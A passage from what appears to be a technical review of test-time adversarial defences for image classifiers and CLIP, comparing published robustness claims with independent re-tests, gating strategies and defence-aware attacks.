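Once the attack has succeeded, the anti-adversary step strengthens the wrong answer. In the three-class example from the previous section, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51, the true class 0.42 and the third class 0.07. The step pushes the wrong class's logit up with a weight of 0.49 and the true class's logit down with a weight of 0.42. We should therefore not expect it to correct an adversarial example that already fools the static model.

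More generally, raising the model's confidence in its top class does not change its prediction. The defended model predicts the same class as the static model for every image, so both have the same decision boundary and adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues found rare exceptions, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracy and which disappeared with smaller steps.

Alfarra and colleagues tested the defence on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found that it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 19 percentage points. The best model, trained with Adversarial Weight Perturbation, rose from 60.53% to 79.21%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 88.25%. Its accuracy under FAB rose from 60.98% to 87.06%, almost the clean accuracy. But FAB searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the defence doesn't move the boundary, so the attack must have failed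 because its gradients no longer led to the boundary.

Croce and colleagues explain that the defence makes the model output high confidence almost everywhere, which flattens the loss that an attacker tries to increase. If the top logit leads by 17, for example, the loss is about 0.00000004, and a small change to the image barely affects it. This hinders both PGD and score-based query attacks such as Square.

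RayS uses only the predicted label, so the flattened scores do not affect it. With 10,000 queries, it reduced the accuracy of both the defended model and the static model to 66.6%. Adversarial examples computed on the static model with APGD lowered both to 63.7%. Since the two models share a decision boundary, the static model's 60.53% under AutoAttack is the better estimate of the defended model's worst case. Alfarra and colleagues had reported 86.0% for both models under attacks that use only labels. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's group used these attacks incorrectly or stopped them too early.

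This method gives no gain against attacks on the static model but a large gain against standard attacks on the defended model. Hedge Defense has the opposite pattern. Attacking the defended model is therefore not enough to make a test reliable, because the defence may only have spoiled the information that the attack needs.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that whatever fools the static model also fools the defended one. They defend the method on the grounds that query attacks are more realistic than attacks with full knowledge of the system, since commercial services usually keep their models' weights secret. They argue that if two models do equally well in the worst case, the one that better resists query attacks is the better choice, especially if the extra resistance requires no retraining and doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

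They support this with a theorem about SimBA, a query attack that changes the image along one randomly chosen direction at a time and keeps the changes that raise the loss. Suppose the attacker's steps have length ε and the defender responds to each with a step of length (1 − c)ε along the same direction. If c is zero or negative, the attack never succeeds. If c is between 0 and 1, the attack needs about 1/c times as many queries when the steps are small, so c = 0.5 roughly doubles the number. The theorem assumes that the defender moves along the attacker's current direction, but the actual defence follows the gradient of the model's loss.

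The argument has some force for attacks that rely on scores, but not for attacks like RayS, which need only labels and are not hindered at all. The defence also adds nothing when an operator returns only labels, because doing so already withholds the scores.

### Restoring the similarity between views of an image

A self-supervised task needs no human labels, because the data supply the answers. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) that attacks on a classifier also harm its performance on such a task, although the attacker does not target that task. The defender can measure this harm without knowing the true class and can try to reverse it.

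Their task is to recognise which altered views come from the same image. The defender makes several views of the received image by cropping it, changing its colours or turning it grey, and does the same with a set of other images. The classifier turns each view into a list of features, and a small two-layer network converts these into a vector z. The contrastive loss for a pair of views i and j from the received image is

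−log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

averaged over all such pairs. Here cos is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over the views that i is compared with, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.5, two views of the received image have a similarity of 0.9, and ten views of other images each have a similarity of 0.1 to the first view. The loss is then 1.10. If an attack lowers the similarity of the matching pair to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.70.

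The defender computes

r = argmin L_s(x′ + r), over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε_d,

where L_s is the contrastive loss and x′ is the received image. As in Hedge Defense, the defender starts from random noise and keeps the image within the defence radius, but takes 40 gradient steps that lower the loss instead of 20 that raise it.

The classifier needs no retraining, but the defender must train the two-layer network on unattacked images beforehand and keep other images for comparison. Croce and colleagues found that inference took 407 times as long as with the static model.

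Mao and colleagues report that their defence raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 7.5 points. Their best model scored 67.79% against AutoAttack, 64.64% against PGD and 63.83% against Carlini-Wagner, with all attacks computed on the static model. Croce and colleagues obtained almost the same result, 63.9%, with APGD examples computed on the static model, which scored 59.4% under this attack. When they attacked the defended model instead, its accuracy fell to 58.4%, a point below the static model's, and to 56.4% when they also fixed the random choices.

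They also found a problem with the comparison images. The released code takes them from the same batch as the received image, and in the tests the attacker had altered the whole batch. In practice, an attacked image could arrive among ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues wrote a version in which the comparison images were separate and hidden from the attacker. This version gave no gain over the static model, even against adversarial examples computed on the static model. Part of the original gain may therefore come from comparing attacked images with each other. (Their batches held 50 images instead of 512, which may have put the defence at a disadvantage, although the smaller batches did reproduce the published gain in the original arrangement.)

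### Making two views agree

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, use a simpler signal. An ordinary image and a flipped, cropped copy of it should produce similar logits. The defender therefore moves the received image to reduce

L_aux(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖²,

where f gives the logits and a₁ and a₂ are two ways of altering the image. At test time, a₁ leaves the image as it is, which ensures that every pixel value receives a gradient, and a₂ flips and crops it. Shi and colleagues call this task label consistency. It uses the classifier itself and needs no second network, but the classifier must learn the task during training, by minimising the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of L_aux on slightly noisy images. They propose this as a cheaper alternative to adversarial training, so the underlying model has almost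 no robustness of its own.

The defender takes five gradient steps of 4/255. For each image, the defender tries a range of defence radii and keeps the smallest one that minimises L_aux. The average loss stops falling at about the radius the attacker used, so the search also gives a rough, slightly high estimate of the attack radius. Croce and colleagues count eleven radii, and so 110 forward and backward passes per image. They measured an inference time 518 times that of the static model, the highest of the nine defences they examined.

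Shi and colleagues report the following accuracies for the smaller of two CIFAR-10 networks, under attacks computed without accounting for the defence. The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks have an L2 limit of 2, and the other two have the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Attack | Without the counter-perturbation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 84.07% |
| Single gradient step | 22.81% | 51.02% |
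| PGD, 20 steps | 0.15% | 51.42% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 73.95% |
| DeepFool | 8.52% | 74.79% |

The single-step attack is far weaker than PGD on the model alone, but slightly stronger with the defence in place. Croce and colleagues treat such a reversal as a warning sign, because 20 well-aimed steps should never do worse than one. When they ran APGD for 1,000 steps with gradients that accounted for the defence, robust accuracy fell from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the model without the counter-perturbation.

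Shi and colleagues also tested two other tasks. In one, the network predicts the image's rotation. This gave 38.53% accuracy against PGD on the same CIFAR-10 network. In the other, used for handwritten digits, a decoder reconstructs the image from the network's features. Croce and colleagues re-tested only label consistency, which had given the best results on CIFAR-10.

### Following a learned discriminator

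Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, train a second network, the discriminator, to tell attacked images from unattacked ones. It takes its input from two layers of the main classifier, which keeps it small. If g(x) is its estimate of the probability that image x has been attacked, the defender looks for

δ = argmin g(x′ + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_d,

and classifies x′ + δ. The usual procedure takes 10 gradient steps of fixed size, and Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 40 times that of the static model. The main classifier, which has already been through adversarial training, stays the same.

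An ordinary discriminator's output may be so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient gives little guidance. Hwang and colleagues therefore train theirs with AVmixup, which adds training points between clean images and points beyond their adversarial examples and gives them intermediate labels. The discriminator's output can then fall gradually as the defender removes the attack.

The table gives Croce and colleagues' results on three datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The unaware attacker computes adversarial examples on the static model, and the aware attacker targets the defended one.

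| Model and attacker | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | CIFAR-100, radius 8/255 | SVHN, radius 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Defended, attacker unaware | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| Defended, attacker aware | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

Hwang and colleagues had reported 52.65% on CIFAR-10. On both CIFAR datasets, an attacker who takes the defence into account does better than one facing no defence, probably because the discriminator is a neural network that an attacker can mislead. The discriminator's gradient can then move an image across the decision boundary when the static model would have classified it correctly.

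The defended model keeps a gain of 18.6 points on SVHN, which seems to be an exception, but the static model was unusually weak. A longer attack lowered the defended model's accuracy to 25.0%, while Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone.

They also re-tested a related method by Qian and colleagues (2021). It takes one large step towards images that the discriminator classifies as clean, with a defence radius twice the attack radius. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 65.07% to 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for the static model.

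### Why the original tests missed these attacks

Mao, Shi, Hwang and their colleagues had all considered attackers who know about the defence. In each case, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and satisfy the defender's objective at the same time, for example by maximising

L(f(x′), y) − β · L_aux(x′),

where β sets the balance between the two aims. With a large β, the attacker looks for an image that the model misclassifies and that gives the defender little reason to change it.

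Mao and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a "lose-lose situation". An attacker who ignores the defence allows it to correct the image, while one who accounts for it uses up part of the permitted change and weakens the attack on the classifier. Shi and colleagues' experiments seem to support this, since accuracy under label consistency rose as β increased.

But the attacker doesn't need to satisfy the defender's objective. The defender may change the image as much as the rules allow, provided that the model misclassifies the result. If δ(x′) is the change the defender will make, the attacker's real aim is to maximise

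L(f(x′ + δ(x′)), y).

The combined objective unnecessarily requires the model to misclassify the image before the defence acts, and it penalises any image that the defence would change. It therefore excludes many images that would fool the defended model. Croce and colleagues instead computed gradients at the defence's output images, which accounts for much of the difference between their results and the original ones.

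The objectives also leave room for such attacks. The contrastive loss is low when views of one image resemble each other, label consistency holds when two views get the same label, and the discriminator's objective is met when an image looks unattacked. None of these conditions involves the true class, so an image can meet all three and still be misclassified. Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, restoring the self-supervised signal raises an upper bound on accuracy, but this does not guarantee higher accuracy.

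### Moving past the original image

Most purification methods try to bring an attacked image back to the original. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024), in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, aim for a point beyond it, further from the decision boundary. To find such points, they run an attack in reverse on labelled images:

x_k = Π[ x_(k−1) − α · sign(∇L(f(x_(k−1)), y)) ], starting from the original image x_0.

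Each step lowers the loss for the true class. Yeh and colleagues call the sequence of points an opposite adversarial path. The label y is not available at test time, so they train a purifier, a network g that learns to predict the point from an attacked image. Training minimises the average of

‖g(x_adv) − x_K‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the purifier's output and the target after K steps. The defender then needs only one pass through the purifier to apply what it has learned.

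The table compares two experiments on conventionally trained ResNet-18 networks. In the first, Yeh and colleagues used the true labels to move the images, then attacked the moved images. In the second, the purifier estimated the same movement from images attacked with PGD.

| Steps K along the path | Robust accuracy, true label known | Robust accuracy, purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18% | 73.13% |
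| 1 | 6.18% | 86.10% |
| 3 | 83.64% | 82.02% |
| 5 | 96.78% | not reported |
| 7 | not reported | 56.21% |
| 10 | 99.86% | not reported |

More steps are always better when the label is available, but without it, one step beyond the original image helps and seven make the result worse overall. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the missing label and the longer distance explain the difference, and they use one step (K = 1) afterwards. The attacker in the second experiment knew only the classifier. On another network, one step raised accuracy from 47.37% to 56.34% against an attack that used BPDA to account for the purifier.

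The full defence combines the purifier with a denoising diffusion model. At each diffusion step, the image moves partly in the direction the diffusion model gives and partly towards the purifier's output. Another version runs two such processes. The second starts from a copy of the image recoloured to match a training image that has already moved along the opposite path. The first supplies the colours for the final result. An attacker has to compute gradients through both processes.

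Yeh and colleagues present this drawback as part of the protection. They compare the two-process version with DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence, on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier. All three attacks in the table are designed to account for the defence.

| Attack | DiffPure: accuracy | DiffPure: attack time per image | Two processes: accuracy | Two processes: attack time per image |
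|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EoT | 80.92% | 593 s | 81.25% | 6,881 s |
| PGD with EoT | 46.88% | 3,633 s | 53.12% | 22,722 s |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | not reported | 93.75% | 20,397 s |

The strongest attack on the new defence takes more than six hours per image and leaves an accuracy of 53.12%. That is 6 points above DiffPure, but the percentages are consistent with a test on only 64 images, where the difference would be four images. The 93.75% accuracy under DiffAttack is not a sign of robustness either, because, as Yeh and colleagues explain, DiffAttack targets a single diffusion process and so misses the second one. They also warn that their results may be too high because they only approximated the gradients. In their own work on DiffPure, computing gradients at every step of the process instead of once for the whole lowered its accuracy under a version of AutoAttack from 76.56%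 to 64.06%.

The extra cost also falls on the defender. In a timing test on four images, the two-process defence took 73 seconds and the attack 7,517, about 103 times as long. For DiffPure, the times were 35 and 2,509 seconds, a ratio of 71. Much of each ratio comes from the 20 random draws over which the attacker averages. At a ratio of 103, the attacker spends more computing time than the defender only if more than about 1% of incoming images are attacked. (The shifted copies of Lao and colleagues also slow the attacker down, making a 100-step PGD attack take eight times as long, but they need no objective, purifier or diffusion model.)

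### Changing the image before anyone attacks it

Moon and colleagues (2022) and Frosio and Kautz (2023) proposed adding the protective change earlier. The image's owner adds it before releasing the image, so the attacker can alter only the protected version. A photographer might do this before uploading a picture, in case someone alters it on its way to an automatic classifier.

This changes the order of moves. In the defences above, the attacker moves first and the defender responds to an image that may already be an adversarial example. Here the owner moves first and has to prepare for every change the attacker might make. A natural objective is

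min over ‖d‖ ≤ ε_d of [ max over ‖a‖ ≤ ε_a of L(f(x + d + a), y) ],

where d is the owner's change and a is the attacker's. It has the same form as adversarial training, except that the owner adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone.

The owner has to act before the attacker, but has the unattacked image and often knows what it shows. If not, the owner can use the model's prediction, which is usually right for an unattacked image. In Pal and Vidal's game, where the boundary is flat, the defender has to choose a shift without seeing the image, so a shift that protects some images leaves others vulnerable. With the same boundary, the owner can move each image directly away from it by the attacker's full distance ε, which cancels the attacker's move and keeps every correctly classified image safe.

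Real boundaries are not flat, but Yeh and colleagues' first experiment gives an idea of what is possible, because it amounts to a pre-emptive change by an owner who knows the label. Five steps raised the robust accuracy of a conventionally trained network from 0.18% to 96.78%. Their formula centres the projection on the previous point rather than the original image, so the total change can grow with every step and may exceed the usual limit of 8/255.

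The protection holds only if the attacker has to start from the released image. An attacker who has the original, or can photograph the same object, can build an adversarial example from that image instead. The method also does nothing about images that attackers produce themselves, such as a prohibited picture altered to get past a content filter. To compute a useful change, the owner must know which model will classify the image or have a similar one. Pre-emptive changes protect particular images, whereas test-time defences are meant to protect a model against any image it receives, so their robust accuracy figures cannot be compared directly.

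### Cost and remaining gain

The table compares the test-time methods on CIFAR-10, with Hedge Defense included for reference. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy over the static model. Claimed gains come from the original papers, and remaining gains come from the re-tests by Croce and colleagues. The two sets of gains were often measured with different attacks, so the drop between them is only a rough guide.

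| Method | Signal | Extra training | Time per image, relative to static model | Gain claimed | Gain left after re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Summed loss of all classes | None | 46× | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Model's current prediction | None | 8× | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Contrastive reversal | Similarity between views of one image | Small network, on unattacked images | 407× | over 7.5 | −1.0 |
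| Label consistency | Agreement between two views | Classifier, jointly with the task | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 |
| AID-Purifier | Discriminator's estimate that the image is attacked | Discriminator, on clean and attacked images | 40× | 1 to 2 | −5.5 |
| Opposite adversarial path, two processes | Learned direction away from the boundary, with a diffusion model | Purifier; diffusion model trained beforehand | Not reported; about twice DiffPure's time | 53.1 | Not among the defences re-tested |

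Of the re-tested methods in the table, only label consistency kept a gain, and it was applied to a model with no robust accuracy. None of the four methods applied to adversarially trained classifiers improved on the static model.

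## Counter-perturbations for vision-language models, and deciding which inputs to change

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large models, so several groups have tried counter-perturbations on models trained without it. Most of this work uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Without a defence, CLIP has almost no robust accuracy, so there is a lot of room for improvement, but a change that corrects its prediction on an attacked image can easily cause an error on an ordinary one. These defences therefore depend heavily on a gate that decides which images to change.

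### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder g does the same for a piece of text. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the image. The similarity for class c is

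s_c = cos(f(x), g(t_c)),

where t_c is the phrase for that class. The class probabilities are the softmax of s_c / T, where T is usually 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat". After division by 0.01, the two logits differ by 3, so CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 95%. A change of only 0.03 in one of the similarities would produce a tie.

An attacker with access to the weights can run PGD on CLIP as on any other classifier. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe did this on 16 datasets. With an attack radius of 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius on CIFAR-10, ten PGD steps lowered average accuracy from 61.51% to 2.70%. With a radius of 4/255, it fell to 0.09%. They also tested three versions of CLIP after brief adversarial training. The most robust reached 28.76% at a radius of 1/255, but its clean accuracy was only 42.30%.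 This loss of clean accuracy is a strong reason to defend CLIP at test time instead of changing its weights.

The reasoning behind Hedge Defense does not apply to a vision-language model without adversarial training, because it relies on adversarial training making the output for the true class steadier.

### Test-time Counterattack

Xing and colleagues propose a method called Test-time Counterattack (TTC), which moves the image's embedding away from where it started. The defender doesn't need the true label, the class names or a second network. With the standard settings, the procedure is as follows:

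1. Compute the embedding f(x) of the received image.
2. Add uniform random noise n of up to 4/255 to each value, and measure the relative drift of the embedding, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
3. If τ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the image with the noise still on it.
4. Otherwise, start from the noise and take two gradient steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, where δ is the total change. Keep every value within 4/255 of the received image.
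5. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with weights proportional to 1, e² and e⁴ (about 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%). Add this average to the received image and classify the result.

The random start is necessary because the distance is zero at the received image, so the gradient there gives no direction. The objective comes from an attack that Schlarmann and colleagues designed for CLIP, which also works without labels. It is still an attack when the defender applies it to an ordinary image, and the gate in step 3 is meant to prevent this.

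The table gives averages over the 16 datasets. Xing and colleagues computed the attacks with PGD on CLIP alone, so the attacker did not know about any of the defences. They gave Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary method the same defence radius of 4/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, radius 1/255 | Robust accuracy, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
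| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| Average over flipped and cropped copies | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC, two steps | 59.75% | 39.17% | not reported |
| TTC, five steps | 55.99% | not reported | 20.63% |

TTC does much better than the two older counter-perturbations, but at the smaller radius it does only moderately better than averaging over nine flipped and cropped copies. The averaging result varied by about 4 points between runs, while TTC's hardly varied.

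The gain for the anti-adversary method is unexpected, because strengthening the model's current answer should not correct an attacked image. The adapted version increases the similarity between the image and the top class name but does not limit the image's similarity to other class names, so one of them can overtake the top one. A fifth of Hedge Defense's average comes from a single medical dataset with two classes, where it scores 44.74%. Even without an attack, CLIP scores only 52.02% on that dataset, which is close to guessing.

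TTC needs more steps against stronger attacks, but the defender doesn't know the attack radius. Using five steps on every image lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.69% to 34.00%. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the attack is unknown.

TTC adds less to the three adversarially trained models. It raised the most robust one from 28.76% to 30.81%. For these models, the gate had to use the original CLIP encoder because adversarial training had made their own encoders much less sensitive to noise.

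### Are attacked images more stable or less?

TTC counterattacks an image when noise moves its embedding unusually little. Wu and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite rule, because they found that small noise changes the model's answer more often on attacked images than on ordinary ones. Xing and colleagues measured how far noise moved the embeddings of 100 images from each dataset, before and after a PGD attack with a radius of 1/255. Under noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of ordinary images. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". Under stronger noise, the movement of attacked images' embeddings increased disproportionately.

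They explain false stability with a linear approximation. For weak noise,

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J·n,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixel values. PGD moves the image along the directions to which CLIP responds most strongly, and random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. However, this is equally true of noise on an ordinary image. If the noise values are independent with standard deviation σ, the average squared drift is σ² times the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. Lower drift therefore means that the derivatives are smaller overall at the attacked image, and the argument does not show why they should be. A more likely reason is that PGD tends to end in flat regions, like those that Walter and colleagues found, where the model is confident of a wrong answer.

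Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured the drift over a much wider range of noise strengths, mainly on a larger CLIP model. With weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than ordinary ones. As the noise grew, they came to drift much more. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and at attack radii of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. It also occurred when the attacker ignored the class names and pushed the image's features away from their original values. In two versions of CLIP with adversarial training, ordinary and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise strength.

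Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack moves the image into a small, isolated region of the embedding space. In their account, only strong noise moves it out, and the embedding then jumps back towards those of ordinary images. Their accuracy figures support this. On eight datasets, PGD with a radius of 4/255 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every attacked image restored it to 60.5%. The same noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images to about 65.5%, so with noise this strong, the attack made little difference to accuracy.

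These results are compatible once the attack, the model and the strength of the noise are taken together:

| Model | Attack | Noise | Attacked images compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifiers (Wu and colleagues) | FAB, Square, RayS | 8/255 | Less stable |
| Conventionally trained classifier (Wu and colleagues) | PGD | 8/255 | More stable: none return to the true class |
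| CLIP (Xing and colleagues) | PGD | 1/255 and 4/255 | More stable |
| CLIP (Malik and colleagues) | PGD | Well above the attack radius | Less stable |
| Adversarially trained CLIP (Malik and colleagues) | PGD | All strengths tested | About the same |

Much of the disagreement between Wu's group and Xing's comes from their use of different attacks. Wu and colleagues saw the largest effects with attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, while Xing and colleagues used PGD, which continues further. The two groups' results for PGD on models without adversarial training are similar, since noise restored none of Wu's PGD images but spoiled some answers on ordinary images. The groups also used different measures. Wu and colleagues counted changed answers, while Xing and colleagues measured distances between embeddings, and an image right next to the boundary can change class even if its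 embedding barely moves.

The shape of the boundary may explain the effects of strong noise and of adversarial training. Accuracy recovers from 0.01% to 60.5%, which is about 80% of what was lost. With a flat boundary, at most half could be recovered, so the boundaries around these images must curve, as they seem to on Wu's conventionally trained classifier. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, which would remove this effect.

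### What a gate costs

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm sends an ordinary image to the counterattack, which may spoil a correct answer. A miss leaves an attacked image as it is, and CLIP then almost always misclassifies it. If a share p of the incoming images are attacked, the overall accuracy is roughly

(1 − p)(A − a·h) + p(1 − m)R.

Here A is CLIP's clean accuracy, a is the false-alarm rate, and h is the accuracy lost on ordinary images that the defender counterattacks by mistake. m is the miss rate, and R is the accuracy on attacked images after a counterattack. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so the best setting depends on p.

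Xing and colleagues tried several thresholds for TTC, with two steps and an attack radius of 1/255. At a higher threshold, the defender counterattacks more images. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the share of images above which attacks are common enough to make that row's threshold better than the one in the row above, if all mistakes are equally bad.

| Threshold for τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attacked share that justifies the increase |
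|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63% | 4.56% | n/a |
| 0.10 | 61.46% | 18.14% | 1% |
| 0.15 | 61.00% | 31.84% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 59.75% | 39.17% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 57.31% | 42.62% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 54.18% | 43.89% | 71% |

The standard threshold of 0.2 is therefore a good choice only if attacks are common, and it suits some datasets better than others. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy of 81.18% is identical to that of random noise alone, so the gate exempts practically every clean image from the counterattack. But it also exempts many attacked images, and robust accuracy is only 28.75%, compared with 52.36% at a threshold of 0.4. On ImageNet, the main problem is that the gate lets too many clean images through to the counterattack. TTC's clean accuracy is 49.39%, against 59.34% with noise alone, and raising the threshold to 0.4 would add only 2.5 points of robust accuracy.

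The reversal under strong noise offers a better signal. Malik and colleagues add uniform noise of up to 24/255 to a copy of the image and measure the distance between the embeddings of the copy and the original, without dividing by the length of the original's embedding. If the distance exceeds 0.85, they counterattack the original image. Otherwise they classify it unchanged, whereas TTC leaves its test noise on the image. This test requires one extra pass through the image encoder.

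They replaced TTC's own gate with this one and compared the results on eight datasets, using a 100-step PGD attack with a radius of 4/255. The last column, again calculated from their figures, gives the share of images above which, if attacked, the defended system is more accurate overall than undefended CLIP.

| Gate used with TTC | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average of the two | Break-even share of attacked images |
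|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every image counterattacked | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% | 44% |
| Low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% | 17% |
| High drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 4% |

The new gate improves the average from 65.7% to 71.4%, and nearly all of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. TTC's gate sends more than 25% of ordinary images to the counterattack, while the new one sends fewer than 10%. Both gates rarely miss an adversarial image, since robust accuracy is only about a point lower than when the defender counterattacks every image.

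The average of clean and robust accuracy equals overall accuracy when half of all incoming images are attacked, a much larger share than most systems face. If attackers altered one image in a hundred, undefended CLIP would be about 2 points more accurate overall than CLIP with the better gate. A defender may still prefer the gate if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

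The gate also helps AOM, which averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of an image and moves the image's embedding towards or past that average. In its strongest setting, AOM alone scored 53.9% on ordinary images and 73.7% on attacked ones. With the gate, it scored 72.9% and 72.4%.

Malik and colleagues chose the noise strength and the threshold on the same eight datasets, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. They tuned TTC's gate on those datasets too, which keeps the comparison fair. A more serious limitation is that they computed the attacks on undefended CLIP. They argue that this is realistic because attackers can download the public model but will not know what an operator has added to it. On adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the gate has no usable signal.

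### Comparing two noise strengths

An earlier defence, *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), had already used the reversal that Malik and colleagues describe as overlooked. It measures the drift under noise of 4/255 and again under 32/255, subtracts the first drift from the second, and divides by the length of the original embedding. If the result, τ, exceeds 0.32, it treats the image as attacked.

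The counterattack has the same objective as TTC, but it starts from Gaussian noise, and a small attention module that needs no training calculates its strength for each image from CLIP's features. Images below the threshold also receive the counterattack, usually in a weaker form. The defender multiplies the change by exp(10(τ − 0.32)), so an image with τ = 0.12 receives about 14% of it. The defender applies the full change, however, if the counterattack lengthens the embedding by more than 12.5%. Deng and colleagues found that strong attacks shorten the embedding, so they treat such a recovery as a sign of an attack. Finally, they average CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image.

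On the same 16 datasets with an attack radius of 1/255, FPT-Noise reached 55.11% accuracy against PGD, 56.86% against AutoAttack, and about 60% on clean images. It took 44 milliseconds per image, while TTC took 26. Some of the gain probably comes from averaging over the copies, which on its own reached 33.28% against PGD in Xing and colleagues' tests. Deng and colleagues removed or replaced the other main parts of their method one at a time, but didn't do this for the averaging.

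Their results also suggest a weakness in TTC's gate. Under AutoAttack, TTC's robust accuracy was only 6.89%, although the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Putting TTC's gate into FPT-Noise lowered accuracy from 56.86% to 10.38% under AutoAttack, but only from 55.11% to 46.72% under PGD. AutoAttack's images apparently do not show the false stability that TTC's gate is meant to detect. These figures need independent confirmation, because the paper's AutoAttack results for Hedge Defense are identical to those of undefended CLIP on all 16 datasets, which suggests an error.

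### Correcting the embedding instead of the image

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) changes the image's embedding rather than the image itself. It makes five views of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It then computes the difference between each view's embedding and the original's, and averages the five differences. The gate measures how well the differences agree by taking the average cosine similarity between each one and their mean. This score would be 1 for five identical differences and about 0.45 for five unrelated ones of equal length.

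An attack depends on the exact position of the pixels, so flipping or rotating the image should weaken it and shift the embedding in roughly the same direction each time. On an ordinary image, the shifts should be more scattered. If the score exceeds 0.85, the defender adds seven times the average difference to the embedding and classifies the result. According to Su and Balogh, this restores the image's original meaning. However, the printed formulas subtract each view's embedding from the original image's embedding, so adding the average difference would push the embedding away from the views. This contradicts their explanation, so the formulas may contain a sign error.

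ATAC takes 18 seconds to process 1,000 images, about the same as TTC and five times as long as CLIP alone. Its robust accuracy averaged 80.94% across 13 datasets under PGD attacks with a radius of 4/255. Undefended CLIP scores 62.57% on the same images before the attack. A defence that only undid the attack could not do better than 62.57%, so ATAC must be using some extra information.

Su and Balogh argue that it comes from the attacker. PGD uses the true label to push the embedding away from the correct class. A defender who reverses that push recovers some of the attacker's information, including the labels of images that CLIP would have misclassified even without the attack. They tested this on six datasets by varying how much the attack depends on the label.

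| Attack on undefended CLIP | Robust accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| PGD, radius 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD, stopped at the first success | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without a label | 37.51% |
| PGD aimed at a particular wrong class | 35.44% |

A larger attack makes the defence more accurate, and an attack that doesn't use the true label roughly halves its accuracy. This supports their explanation and means that the 80.94% mostly reflects how PGD works. An attacker who knows nothing about ATAC can lower the figure considerably by targeting a wrong class.

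### Attackers who know about the gate

Xing and colleagues described a defence-aware attack on TTC but reported no results for it. Su and Balogh ran attacks of this kind on both TTC and ATAC. A gate either changes the image's classification or leaves it alone, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They then tried two strategies:

- The "Avoid" attack looks for an image that fools undefended CLIP and that the gate lets through. Against ATAC, the attacker raises the loss while making the five differences agree less. Against TTC, the attacker raises the drift.
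- The "Lure" attack deliberately triggers the defence and looks for an image that CLIP misclassifies after the correction.

The table gives the average robust accuracy on six datasets with an attack radius of 4/255.

| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, unaware of the defence | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Lure | 1.28% | 7.21% |

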